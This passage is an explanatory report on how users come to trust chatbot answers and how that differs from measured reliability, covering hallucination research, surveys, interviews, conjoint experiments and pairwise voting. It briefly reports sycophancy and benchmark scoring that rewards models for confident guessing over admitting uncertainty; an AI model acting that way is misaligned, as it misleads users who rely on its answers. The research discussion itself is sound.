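# What makes users trust language model answers: stated preferences and measured reliability

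## What is the difference between trusting an answer and the answer being reliable?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models, as do the AI summaries that search engines place above their links. People ask them factual questions about things like a symptom, a tax rule or the year a treaty came into force, and they may believe an answer whether or not it is correct. Researchers measure belief with questionnaires and correctness with answer keys, and they separately observe what people do with the answers. A change to a chatbot can affect any of these without affecting the others, so when a study finds that some feature "increases trust", readers need to check what it measured.

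### Why a wrong answer can read as well as a right one

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until the probabilities it assigns to the next token (a word or a piece of one) fit that text closely. To produce an answer, the model generates one token, adds it to the text so far and predicts again, until the answer is complete. The model doesn't look anything up during this process, and it produces correct and invented dates by the same procedure and in the same kind of sentence.

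Language models tend to get the wording of a sentence right more often than a date in it, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. They compare generating a statement with classifying one. Any language model can serve as a classifier if a statement counts as valid when the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. A model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misclassifying statements drawn from an even mix of valid and false ones. Where no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier does little better than chance, so most of the birthdays the model generates will be wrong.

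The proof implies, as a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the training text is true. This result applies to a model that has completed only the first stage of training. Later training removes many of the errors, and those that remain are hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the model's sources. For an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have seen a neatly formatted date with no sign that it was wrong.

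Later training leaves such answers in place partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that abstains when it is unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues compare two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything, with an error rate above three quarters, but was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

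A retrieval system fetches documents, from the web or a private collection, and adds them to the text from which the model predicts, so the model no longer has to rely on its training for an obscure date. Kalai and colleagues accept the evidence that this reduces hallucination, but they point out that the usual scoring still favours guessing when the search finds no clear answer, and that search doesn't help a model count the letters in a word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rules out 100% accuracy even with search, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but notes that a model can still abstain. Even with retrieval, the model composes its answer token by token and can misstate the page it has retrieved.

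Retrieval also often changes how an answer looks, because the system can show links to the pages it fetched. Links and confidence labels are trust cues, visible features that users judge an answer by. A cue may or may not indicate whether the answer is right.

### A belief, an act and a test result

Trust is a person's belief that an answer or a system is dependable. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search responses to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and asked how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that each response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The accuracy item records whether the participant *thinks* the response is accurate, so a false response can still score a seven.

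Reliance is what a person does with an answer, such as accepting it, acting on it or leaving it unchecked. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that trust guides reliance on automated machinery, especially when a system is too complex for its operators to understand fully. But trust doesn't determine reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Someone close to a deadline may use a paragraph they only half believe, and someone who fully believes an answer about a drug dose may still check it. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who gave higher trust ratings also spent less time evaluating the results, so ratings are some evidence about behaviour, though a poor substitute for observing it.

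People use the word "trust" both for believing an answer and for being willing to act on it, which makes trust ratings harder to interpret. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries about their use of ChatGPT. One participant reported trusting its information "100%" if a mistake would not matter, and "more like 70-80%" if the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes made this participant less willing to act on an answer, which the participant described as lower trust, but they did not make the answer less likely to be right.

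Reliability is how often, and how consistently, a system answers a set of questions correctly when tested against a known standard. A system can be right often without being right consistently, as a recent test from Google shows. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to get all four variants right on four attempts each, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%. Neither figure estimates the error rate in everyday use, because the test allowed no search and kept only questions that some model had already failed. But a user who gets one good answer and infers that the next question of the same sort is safe is trusting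 the system to be consistent without having tested whether it is.

Much research on trust begins by asking people what they want, so stated preferences also need to be distinguished from revealed ones. A stated preference is what people say they want or would do. A revealed preference is what their choices or logged behaviour show they favour, and a common source is pairwise votes, in which a person picks one of two answers to the same question. Researchers' labels do not always make clear which kind they have measured. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), for example, measures *intended reliance*, which sounds like behaviour but is participants' stated willingness to rely on a system in later tasks. Surveys of habits also record what people say they do. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output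 without checking it. Revealed preferences are closer to behaviour, but a vote shows only which answer the voter liked better, and the voter may have had no way to tell which one was true.

### One hundred answers

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. (Lee and See used the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for automation.) Discernment combines the two by subtracting the share of wrong answers a person accepts from the share of right answers they accept. Someone who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones scores 100 points, while someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

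Experiments define acceptance differently. In many, participants first give their own answer, then see the AI's, then decide again. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) look only at cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, since someone who already agreed has not relied on it. Other experiments show the AI's answer from the start and count every agreement as acceptance. This is closer to most chatbot use, where people ask because they have no answer of their own, but it also counts people who would have given the same answer without the AI. Acceptance rates from the two designs are therefore not comparable.

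Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A user accepts 64 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones, or 80% and 70%. Discernment is the difference between those rates, 10 percentage points. The user makes 70 correct decisions by accepting 64 right answers and rejecting 6 wrong ones.

The developer then adds a trust cue, such as a row of links, and the user accepts more answers of both kinds, 76 right and 18 wrong. Alternatively, the developer leaves the display unchanged and improves the model until 95 answers in 100 are right, while the user still accepts right and wrong answers at the original rates.

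| | At the start | With the trust cue | With the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in 100 | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Right answers accepted | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) | 76 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) | 3.5 (70%) |
| Discernment | 10 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 78 | 77.5 |

The cue halves discernment, making the user worse at telling right answers from wrong. The user still makes eight more correct decisions, because most of the answers are right and the user accepts more of them. A user who accepted all 100 without reading them would make 80 correct decisions with no discernment. The gain depends on the share of right answers. On harder questions, where only 40 in 100 are right, the same change in acceptance rates would lower correct decisions from 50 to 44.

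Users make almost as many correct decisions with the better model as with the cue, but their mistakes differ. With the cue, they accept 18 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones, compared with 3.5 and 19 with the better model. This difference hardly matters for a film recommendation, but for a drug dose, accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting a right one. Compared with the starting point, the cue leads users to accept 4 more wrong answers and reject 12 fewer right ones, so it does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A trust rating would not show whether users had come to trust right answers or wrong ones. The cue would probably raise the rating, while the better model leaves trust unchanged and reduces the number of wrong answers accepted by three quarters.

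Schoeffer and colleagues use similar arithmetic to make the general point that two changes to a system can look equally effective when judged by the number of correct decisions, even though one leads people to override the AI more often and the other less. An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows how easily this measure could mislead. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an OpenAI model that was right three times in four. The simplest display gave only the model's verdict, while the most detailed added separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation.

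People accepted right advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest. They also accepted wrong advice more often, 64.6% of the time instead of 56.2%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but Mishra and colleagues conclude that people with the richer display had mostly just agreed with the AI more often. Agreeing every time would have made 75% of their decisions correct. The task was pricing cars with two possible verdicts, which is far from open conversation with a chatbot, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But wherever an AI is usually right, agreeing with it more often can raise accuracy without better discernment.

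Working it out for any other experiment requires the acceptance rate for right answers, the acceptance rate for wrong answers, and the share of answers that were right. Often one of these is missing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because each objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance.

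## What do users say would make them trust an answer more?

People who already search with AI commonly say they would trust it more if they could see where an answer came from. YouGov's July 2026 livestream, *The New Search Journey*, covered its survey of how people in the United States and 18 other markets look things up online. In that survey, according to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*, 16% of people who search with AI said clear links to sources would help most, 15% chose an official source, and 14% wanted several sources side by side. Among people who do not search with AI, 49% said none of the listed features would change their minds.

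YouGov surveyed 19 markets, but these percentages almost certainly describe only the United States. Search Engine Journal doesn't give a country for them, but the same article reports that 69% of online searchers turn first to a search engine when they have a specific question and 16% turn to AI. EMARKETER's *AI search carves out a niche for direct answers* gives the same split next to figures for American users. In Britain, the split is 67% and 21%, and no listed feature would persuade 37% of non-users, according to STM Agency's *What YouGov’s Search and AI Report Tells Us About Online Discovery* (2026). The American report used a sample of 2,000 US adults, according to YouGov's *How is AI changing the way people search for information?* (2026).

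The order of the three features means little. Search Engine Journal puts AI-assisted search at 48% in the United States, so the sample probably included fewer than a thousand AI searchers, and chance could move each percentage by two points either way. If each person picked one feature, as the words "would help most" suggest, 45% of AI searchers chose one of the three features about sources, and the rest chose something else or nothing.

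British AI users likewise told YouGov that official sources, clearer explanations of how the system reached an answer, and visible links would build their confidence. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* lists the same three things, also without percentages.

### Accuracy

Links are easy to include in a survey's list of options because developers can display them, but accuracy comes up more when people answer in their own words. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account in December 2025 to be interviewed by a version of the model, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the replies into categories, and one person's reply could fall into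 several. The most common worry was unreliability, which included hallucinations, fake citations and the burden of checking. It was raised by 26.7% of participants, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, worried 10.8%.

Anthropic asked about worries, not trust, so the 26.7% figure doesn't show how many users would trust a more accurate chatbot more. The respondents were also Claude users who volunteered for an interview about it, so they don't represent the public. In a separate count, 37% said somewhere in the interview that unreliable output gets in the way of good decisions, and about four in five of those were speaking from experience.

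Scientists put accuracy even higher. Anthropic (2025) recruited 125 of them through crowdwork sites for the same kind of automated interview, and concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews. An economist wanted AI to collect information accurately and write the core of a funding application, but could not rely on it to avoid hallucinating. A chemical engineer distrusted answers that changed with the phrasing of the question. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail "kind of defeats the purpose", and a mathematician found that checking the output used up the time the AI had saved.

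Better links would only partly satisfy those last two people, because links make an answer easier to check and they hoped not to have to check it. Wanting easier checking and wanting no checking both appear as "trust" in surveys, but only a more reliable model would satisfy the second wish.

People also say they chose a chatbot mainly for reasons other than accuracy. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 and reported users' reasons for taking up each tool in *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*. The most common reason for every tool was that it was free. Among ChatGPT users, 46% said they had started because it was well known, and 28% mentioned the quality of its results. These users may still sincerely want accuracy, since someone choosing a first chatbot has usually heard its name but had no chance to compare error rates.

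### Sources, and the work of reading them

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at what people want from sources. The researchers work at the University of Copenhagen and at Meta, which has its own chatbot. In March 2025 they interviewed eight Americans for an hour each and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The participants were between 16 and 29 years old and used AI weekly or daily. A group this small and young can show what kinds of things users want, but not how common those wishes are.

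The participants treated sources as proof. They wanted links that were easy to find, attached to specific claims in the answer, and opened in place instead of in a pop-up window. They liked excerpts from the cited page because these showed which part of the answer came from the source and saved them from searching the whole page. They disagreed about how many sources an answer needed. Some thought one credible source was enough, one asked for three different sources, and another suggested "at least 10 good sources".

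The participants also had complaints. Checking takes effort, and one participant admitted that she would probably skip it when in a rush. Another had followed links to websites that did not exist. So these users wanted links to real pages that support the answer, in a form they could check quickly. Yet one participant also said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The link reassured him before he opened it, so a link to a page that contradicted the answer could have reassured him just as much.

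In May 2025 Warren and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey of 1,000 US adults who used at least one of nine AI systems every month. Only 41% thought chatbots gave them "quite a bit" or "very much" of what they needed to judge whether an answer was trustworthy. Most respondents (94.7%) said they checked answers some of the time, while 1.4% said they always did and 3.9% said they never did. The most common methods included looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot supplied, and seeing what other internet users had said.

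Asked what prompts them to check, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure of the information for their own use, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on, and 38.9% mentioned important or high-stakes subjects. But average agreement with "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise" was 3.10 on a five-point scale, almost exactly neutral, and so was average agreement with checking only what seemed obviously false. Many of the people who check "some of the time" probably do so when something looks odd, which would do little to catch a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

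In the Reuters Institute's six-country *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), about a third of people said they consistently click through from AI search answers to the source links, while 28% said they rarely or never do. In a YouGov survey reported by Search Engine Journal, AI searchers said what they most often do after getting an answer: 22% click on the links, 16% compare the answer with other apps, and 17% stop there. Among frequent users, 33% click on the links and 17% stop there.

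On any of these figures, many people ask for links but seldom open them. One reason may be that AI attracts people who want to avoid reading several pages. In a November 2025 survey of 500 AI users by the marketing agency Eight Oh Two, 62% said they chose AI for its quick summaries over "long lists of websites", according to the charting site Voronoi. People can still reasonably want links they will rarely use, since links let them check the few answers that matter. But their wish for links is then weak evidence of how many wrong answers links would help them catch.

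### Official and reliable sources

People say it matters to them whether a chatbot cites a government website or an anonymous blog. The young Americans Warren and colleagues interviewed named government websites, mainstream news organisations and academic papers as credible, and one judged a source by whether people had relied on it for years. In YouGov's American figures, an official source was one percentage point behind clear links.

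Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked about a harder case, in which a chatbot has one answer and then finds a different one online. They recruited 299 American chatbot users through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age and sex. Participants read a short explanation of the problem and had to pass two comprehension questions. They then rated three principles, each with a worked example, on a nine-point scale, and said how their trust and use would change if they learned that a chatbot broke each one. The table gives the share of participants who were on the agreeing side of the midpoint for each principle, and the shares who said they would trust the chatbot less and use it less.

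| Principle for a chatbot | Agree with it | Would trust a chatbot that broke it less | Would use it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise an answer more for a more reliable source | 95.8% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| Revise an answer more when the new claim is closer to the truth | 93.0% | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 84.3% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

(The first row covers only the 144 people in the second round, because the first round's example for that principle had a wording problem.)

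The content of the principles partly explains why agreement is this high. In one example, a chatbot first answers that Africa has 50 countries, and participants learn that the true number is 54 before judging whether the chatbot should move towards a source that gives 53 or one that gives 40. In actual use, neither the chatbot nor its user has the true answer to check against. Endorsing the second or third principle is therefore close to saying that chatbots should be right. Of the three, the first principle is the most useful evidence of what people want from sources, because it is the only one a chatbot could follow without already knowing the truth.

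The models did not weigh sources the way participants wanted. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave 13 models numerical questions and then told them that a named news site had a different answer. How far a model moved its answer had almost no relation to how reliable the site was, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Larger or newer models were not consistently better, though the newest one tested was GPT-5, from 2025. By their own account, most participants would trust all 13 models less if they knew this, but a user who sees one finished answer cannot tell how the model weighed its sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that these properties affect what users do, but the ratings are people's predictions about their own behavior, made after someone had explained the fault to them.

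There is less evidence about verified data. A chatbot can link to an official page after writing its answer from other material, or it can draw the answer from a database that specialists have checked. Users who ask for "an official source" might mean either, and the published results do not distinguish between the two.

### Stated uncertainty and the meaning of "confidence"

Many users say they would like a chatbot to admit when it is unsure. Warren and colleagues asked their 1,000 survey respondents how important it would be, for ten kinds of topic, to know that a chatbot was not confident in its response. The share who considered it important was highest for health and medical advice (79%), legal matters (77%) and financial decisions (72%), and lower for everyday needs such as recipes and trip planning (59%) and for role-play and games (42%). The Reuters Institute found a similar divide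 in six countries, where trust in AI search answers became conditional for health and politics, and many people checked such answers against traditional sources.

Few people in the survey asked the chatbot to rate its confidence in an answer. This and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of checking an answer. Users may doubt that the rating would mean anything, or they may never have thought to ask.

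All eight interviewees thought it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact. One said it would tell him "how much research I should put in myself". But they didn't agree on what the percentage measured, and several moved from one meaning to another within the same interview. Suppose a chatbot writes an answer containing twenty statements and marks it "85%", the figure on one of the mock-ups. The interviewees' readings would lead to quite different conclusions:

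- The answer as a whole has an 85% chance of being correct.
- Seventeen of the twenty statements are correct and three are wrong.
- Seventeen of the twenty statements come from the cited source, which may itself be mistaken.

One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. A user who interprets the same score as a 15% risk of error has reason to check the answer if that risk is too high, and one who interprets it as meaning that the answer contains three errors has reason to look for them. The same score could make one user more careful and another less careful, yet a survey that records only whether people want a confidence score would count them as agreeing.

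A chatbot is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, and that confidence has to refer to one definite claim. If "85%" means the chance that the whole answer is right, a perfectly calibrated chatbot is wrong in 15 of every 100 answers with that label. Interviewees were not prepared for such errors and considered a high-confidence answer that turned out wrong a serious fault, though they found a low-confidence answer that turned out right odd but acceptable. One said "I'll be very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI. A user who reacted that way would eventually abandon even a perfectly calibrated chatbot.

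He also said of the confidence score, when his own health was at stake, "I would want it to be 100%." No chatbot could accurately report that score for most medical questions. When he asked for a confidence score, he was partly asking for certainty, and perhaps others were too.

Several interviewees saw that a score alone could not settle the matter. They wanted to know how the system had arrived at it, and they asked for sources so that they could judge for themselves. One suggested marking the shakier parts of an answer in bold, with a request to fact-check them. That would at least tell the reader where to look, which a single percentage for the whole answer does not. (In the experiment that Warren and colleagues ran afterwards, confidence and source displays affected people's impressions of a chatbot only until they learned whether its answer was right.)

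### Human review and clarifying questions

The surveys above give no figure for how many people want review by a human expert or questions from the chatbot before it answers, though either might raise trust. The lack of figures may be due more to the choice of survey questions than to what users want.

The closest evidence on human review is about people who consult someone themselves. Warren and colleagues listed seven ways of checking an answer, including talking to a friend, colleague or relative and talking to someone with expertise. Both were in the middle, less common than searching online and more common than asking the AI how confident it was. In the Which? survey, 19% of people who search with AI said they often or always use it in place of advice from a healthcare professional, as did 30% of those aged 18 to 34. We can't tell from either result whether people would trust an answer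 more if a doctor had reviewed it, since someone who asks a chatbot because a doctor is expensive or hard to reach might value such a review highly.

A clarifying question is one the model asks about the user's needs before it answers, such as whether the person asking about a dose is an adult or a child. Which? found that 55% of AI search users, and 73% of frequent users, ask follow-up questions to a reasonable or great extent to improve their results. Users usually ask these questions after a first answer has fallen short. The finding shows that many people expect a longer exchange to give better results, but not that they want the chatbot to question them first.

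The interviews by Warren and colleagues unintentionally came close to testing this. In the mock-up, the chatbot asked for more information before answering the user's question about side effects. The researchers planned to ask participants about information accuracy, confidence, sources and the effect of context, but not about the chatbot's question. One participant was nevertheless unsure whether the system had understood her correctly and would look up the right information, a worry that such a question might address. A link or confidence score would not help much with that, since an answer can be accurate and well sourced and still answer something the user did not ask.

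Survey respondents may not mention clarifying questions because they are asked what would make them trust an *answer*. That wording encourages them to think of things attached to the finished text, such as links, labels and named experts. A question that comes before the answer and changes its content is harder to picture, so the lack of such replies is not evidence that users do not want clarifying questions.

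### People who do not use AI

Almost everything above describes people who already use AI. Warren and colleagues excluded 1,586 people from their survey for using it less than once a month and kept 1,000. Ashkinaze and colleagues required some experience with a chatbot, and Anthropic recruited its own customers for its large study. Such samples probably miss people who gave up on chatbots after one misled them, and those people might have the clearest idea of what would have to change.

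The main evidence on non-users comes from YouGov, and most of it shows reluctance. Among non-users, 49% of Americans and 37% of Britons said no listed feature would help. In the US, 68% of non-users were uncomfortable with AI assistants using their data to tailor answers, and only 4% expected to start using AI for search in the coming year. STM Agency reports that 12% of British non-users expected to use it more and 59% did not expect to start at all.

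Search Engine Journal concludes that no design change will win over the 49%. That may be true, but the figure has other possible explanations. Some non-users may be content with search engines. Others may object to AI for reasons other than accuracy, such as privacy. And some may think that if they can't trust the answer, they can't trust its link or confidence score either. One non-user told Which? that "it's better to search directly from trusted sources". This person values reliable sources as much as the AI users do, but sees no need to reach them through a chatbot.

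Search Engine Journal, following YouGov, says that transparency features do more to deepen existing users' trust than to convert non-users. The published figures are not enough to show this, because they include the share of non-users who said nothing on the list would help, but not the same share for users. Even among AI searchers, no single feature was the first choice of more than about one person in six.

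## How are these preferences found out, and does the method change the result?

YouGov let AI searchers choose only one feature, so its 16% for clear links counts only the people who put links first. The figure might have been much higher if they could have ticked every feature that would help. For example, if 100 people all want links but 60 of them want official sources even more, 40% will choose links when they can pick only one feature, and 100% will when they can select all that apply. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the shares for three reasons to check an answer add up to about 150%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason, and those figures aren't comparable with YouGov's.

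A closed list also measures only the features its designers thought to include. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a survey of chatbot users in which the researchers added DeepSeek and Mistral to the list after about 80 responses, because so many people had typed one or the other under "Other". The addition made no obvious difference. The first half of the survey had 38 DeepSeek users and the second half had 20. But typing the name of a product you use is much easier than thinking, unprompted, of a feature that no chatbot offers.

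Some surveys have people rate the importance of each attribute separately, so they don't have to choose between them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate what mattered to them in an AI's responses. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7, fluency 86.8 and safety 80.5. Thirty-three people gave the same score to all seven attributes in the analysis. Ratings like these show that people want nearly all of the attributes, but don't show which ones they would give up to get others.

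### People's own words

Researchers can also ask an open question, without a list of options, and count how many people mention each subject. Someone who doesn't mention sources may still want them, and the count depends on who or what sorts the replies. Chen and colleagues wrote computer rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in PRISM participants' comments. The rules identified requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. Both figures are probably too low, because an independent coder's reading of a sample showed that the rules had caught only about a fifth of the requests, mostly the explicit ones.

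Interviews allow follow-up questions. Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees four ways of displaying a chatbot's confidence, in shuffled order, and then the same percentage labelled "confidence", "reliability" or "certainty". The interviewer could ask what the number meant, and so found that people disagreed about it, which a tick-box question would not have shown.

The interviewees were looking at mock-ups of a conversation about someone else's medicine. The researchers chose a medical question to make people think about high stakes, which may have made sources and confidence seem more important than a question about a recipe would have. The 17-year-old who said he would probably stop using AI after a confident error had only imagined the error. Mock-ups can show how people interpret a feature before anyone builds it, but they are a poor way to predict whether people will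 use it.

### Ratings after use

Ratings collected after use are at least about an answer the person has read. In PRISM, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues estimated how scores varied with measurable features of the text, comparing only responses to the same message. Length had the strongest association with score, although none of the sliders covered it. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, other features being equal. Relevance to the question was associated with scores 3.7 points higher, and language that refused or disclaimed with scores 2.1 points lower.

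How well the sliders predicted these scores depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each attribute. They first used features of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words as a stand-in for "factual". On average, people who gave an attribute higher priority did not give detectably higher scores when its stand-in was more prominent. But they did give higher scores to models that *other* participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. People's stated priorities were therefore somewhat related to the scores they gave, but a study using only text features would have missed this.

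Neither measure involved checking facts. Longer responses also seemed more factual to people, so someone who wants accuracy may reward length instead. The models were from 2023 and their answers were short, with a median of 57 words, so length may matter less when every answer is long.

The wording of a rating question can also suggest the answer. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications*, describe EZCollegeApp, a system that drafts answers for application forms and cites its source documents. They asked evaluators whether the citations "increase your confidence" that an answer was correct and based on their own "actual experiences". They report that 89% gave a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and conclude that citations increase trust.

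The question states the effect and its direction, so an evaluator with no strong view can just agree. It also asks people to work out how confident they would have been without the citations, which few can do reliably. A fairer test would show the answers with citations to some evaluators and without citations to others, then ask everyone how much they trusted the answers. Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

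The 89% figure has other problems. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot with ten evaluators, five students and five counsellors. Since 89% of ten is not a whole number, the figure may be a share of individual ratings rather than of people. The student profiles were also invented, so the "actual experiences" were not those of any evaluator. A separate automated check found 92% of the citations relevant, but it measured how closely an answer resembled the cited passage. An answer with the wrong exam date would resemble the cited score report almost as closely as one with the right date.

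### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment, also called a discrete-choice experiment, makes participants weigh features against each other. They read descriptions of two products with randomly varied features, choose one, and repeat this with new pairs. For example, the products might be chatbots that answer accurately 80% or 95% of the time, show links or don't, and are free or cost 10 dollars a month. The table gives invented results for how often participants chose each kind of chatbot when it appeared.

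| | Free | 10 dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, with links | 82% | 57% |
| 95% accurate, no links | 78% | 53% |
| 80% accurate, with links | 53% | 28% |
| 80% accurate, no links | 37% | 12% |

People chose the more accurate chatbots 67.5% of the time on average and the less accurate ones 32.5%, so the effect of accuracy is 35 percentage points. The same calculation gives 10 points for links and 25 for being free. Researchers call each of these an average marginal component effect, which *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) defines as the mean change in the probability of a choice when one level of a feature replaces another. Links appear equally often on accurate and inaccurate chatbots, so accuracy can't explain their 10-point effect. But links increase how often people choose the more accurate chatbots by only 4 points, compared with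 16 for the less accurate ones.

*Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 957 patients at a hospital in Hebei, China, between December 2022 and February 2023. Each woman saw seven pairs of imaginary health chatbots and chose one or neither from each pair. The chatbots differed in accuracy, clarity, practical usefulness, subject matter, data collection and monthly price. The researchers estimated a coefficient for each feature, which is larger the more the feature attracts choices. Raising accuracy from 60% to 100% had a coefficient of 0.94, which means the more accurate of two otherwise identical chatbots would get about 72% of the choices between them. Each extra yuan of price had a coefficient of −0.095, so the gain in accuracy was worth about 9.9 yuan a month (0.94 divided by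 0.095), or roughly 1.40 US dollars.

Wang and colleagues rank usefulness first, accuracy second and price near the bottom, with 2.5% of the total importance. But they calculate importance over the whole range of accuracy and over a change of only one yuan in price. Prices in the experiment ran from 0 to 20 yuan. Over that range, price has a coefficient of 1.9 and ranks first, with about a third of the total. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 28 choice experiments, use the full range when they calculate importance themselves. The ranking still depends on the range the researchers chose. If the most expensive chatbot in Wang and colleagues' experiment had cost 5 yuan, price would have ranked below accuracy.

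An American experiment on medical AI, though not chatbots, recorded both people's choices and the reasons they gave. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to choose between visits at which an AI would diagnose a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI performed better than a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner, and 18.4 points more likely if a clinician was present. Yet when they explained their first choice in their own words, similar shares mentioned performance (25.7%) and the clinician (22.7%). Much of performance's larger effect on choices came from the wide range of performance offered. An AI only as good as a general practitioner gained 19.1 points over one that was worse, about the same as the gain from a clinician's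 presence.

Researchers also choose which features participants compare. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the most common usability feature was how a system presents information, but it was the least important feature overall in 9 of 30 applications. Effectiveness was the most important in 17. Wang and colleagues did not vary whether their chatbots showed sources, so their experiment can't measure how much users value them. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a plan for a larger experiment with about 5,000 Americans, which lists provider, performance, access and price as features.

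Participants in these experiments don't face the consequences of their choices, which can lead to hypothetical bias, a gap between what people choose on paper and what they choose when their own money or health is at stake. The women in Hebei, for example, did not have to pay the 9.9 yuan. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices, but high accuracy is easy to reach when most people choose the same thing. If nine people in ten use a free chatbot, predicting "free" for everyone is right 90% of the time. Bracic and colleagues themselves warn that preferences in an online survey might not match behaviour.

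The experiment tells people how accurate each chatbot is, but users of a real chatbot have to guess. For chatbots, this is a bigger problem than the missing money. Someone could always choose the 95% accurate chatbot in a conjoint experiment, then prefer the longer of two actual answers because it looks better researched.

### Pairwise votes

When people vote between pairs of answers, the Bradley-Terry model can turn their votes into scores. It gives each chatbot a score, *s*, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

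$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Two chatbots with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. If A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, its score is about 1.1 higher. With many chatbots, a computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable.

A chatbot might win because voters like its links, whatever they think of the rest of the answer. To separate the two, researchers can add a term for the number of citations, *c*, in each answer:

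$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[(s_A-s_B)+\beta(c_A-c_B)]}}$$

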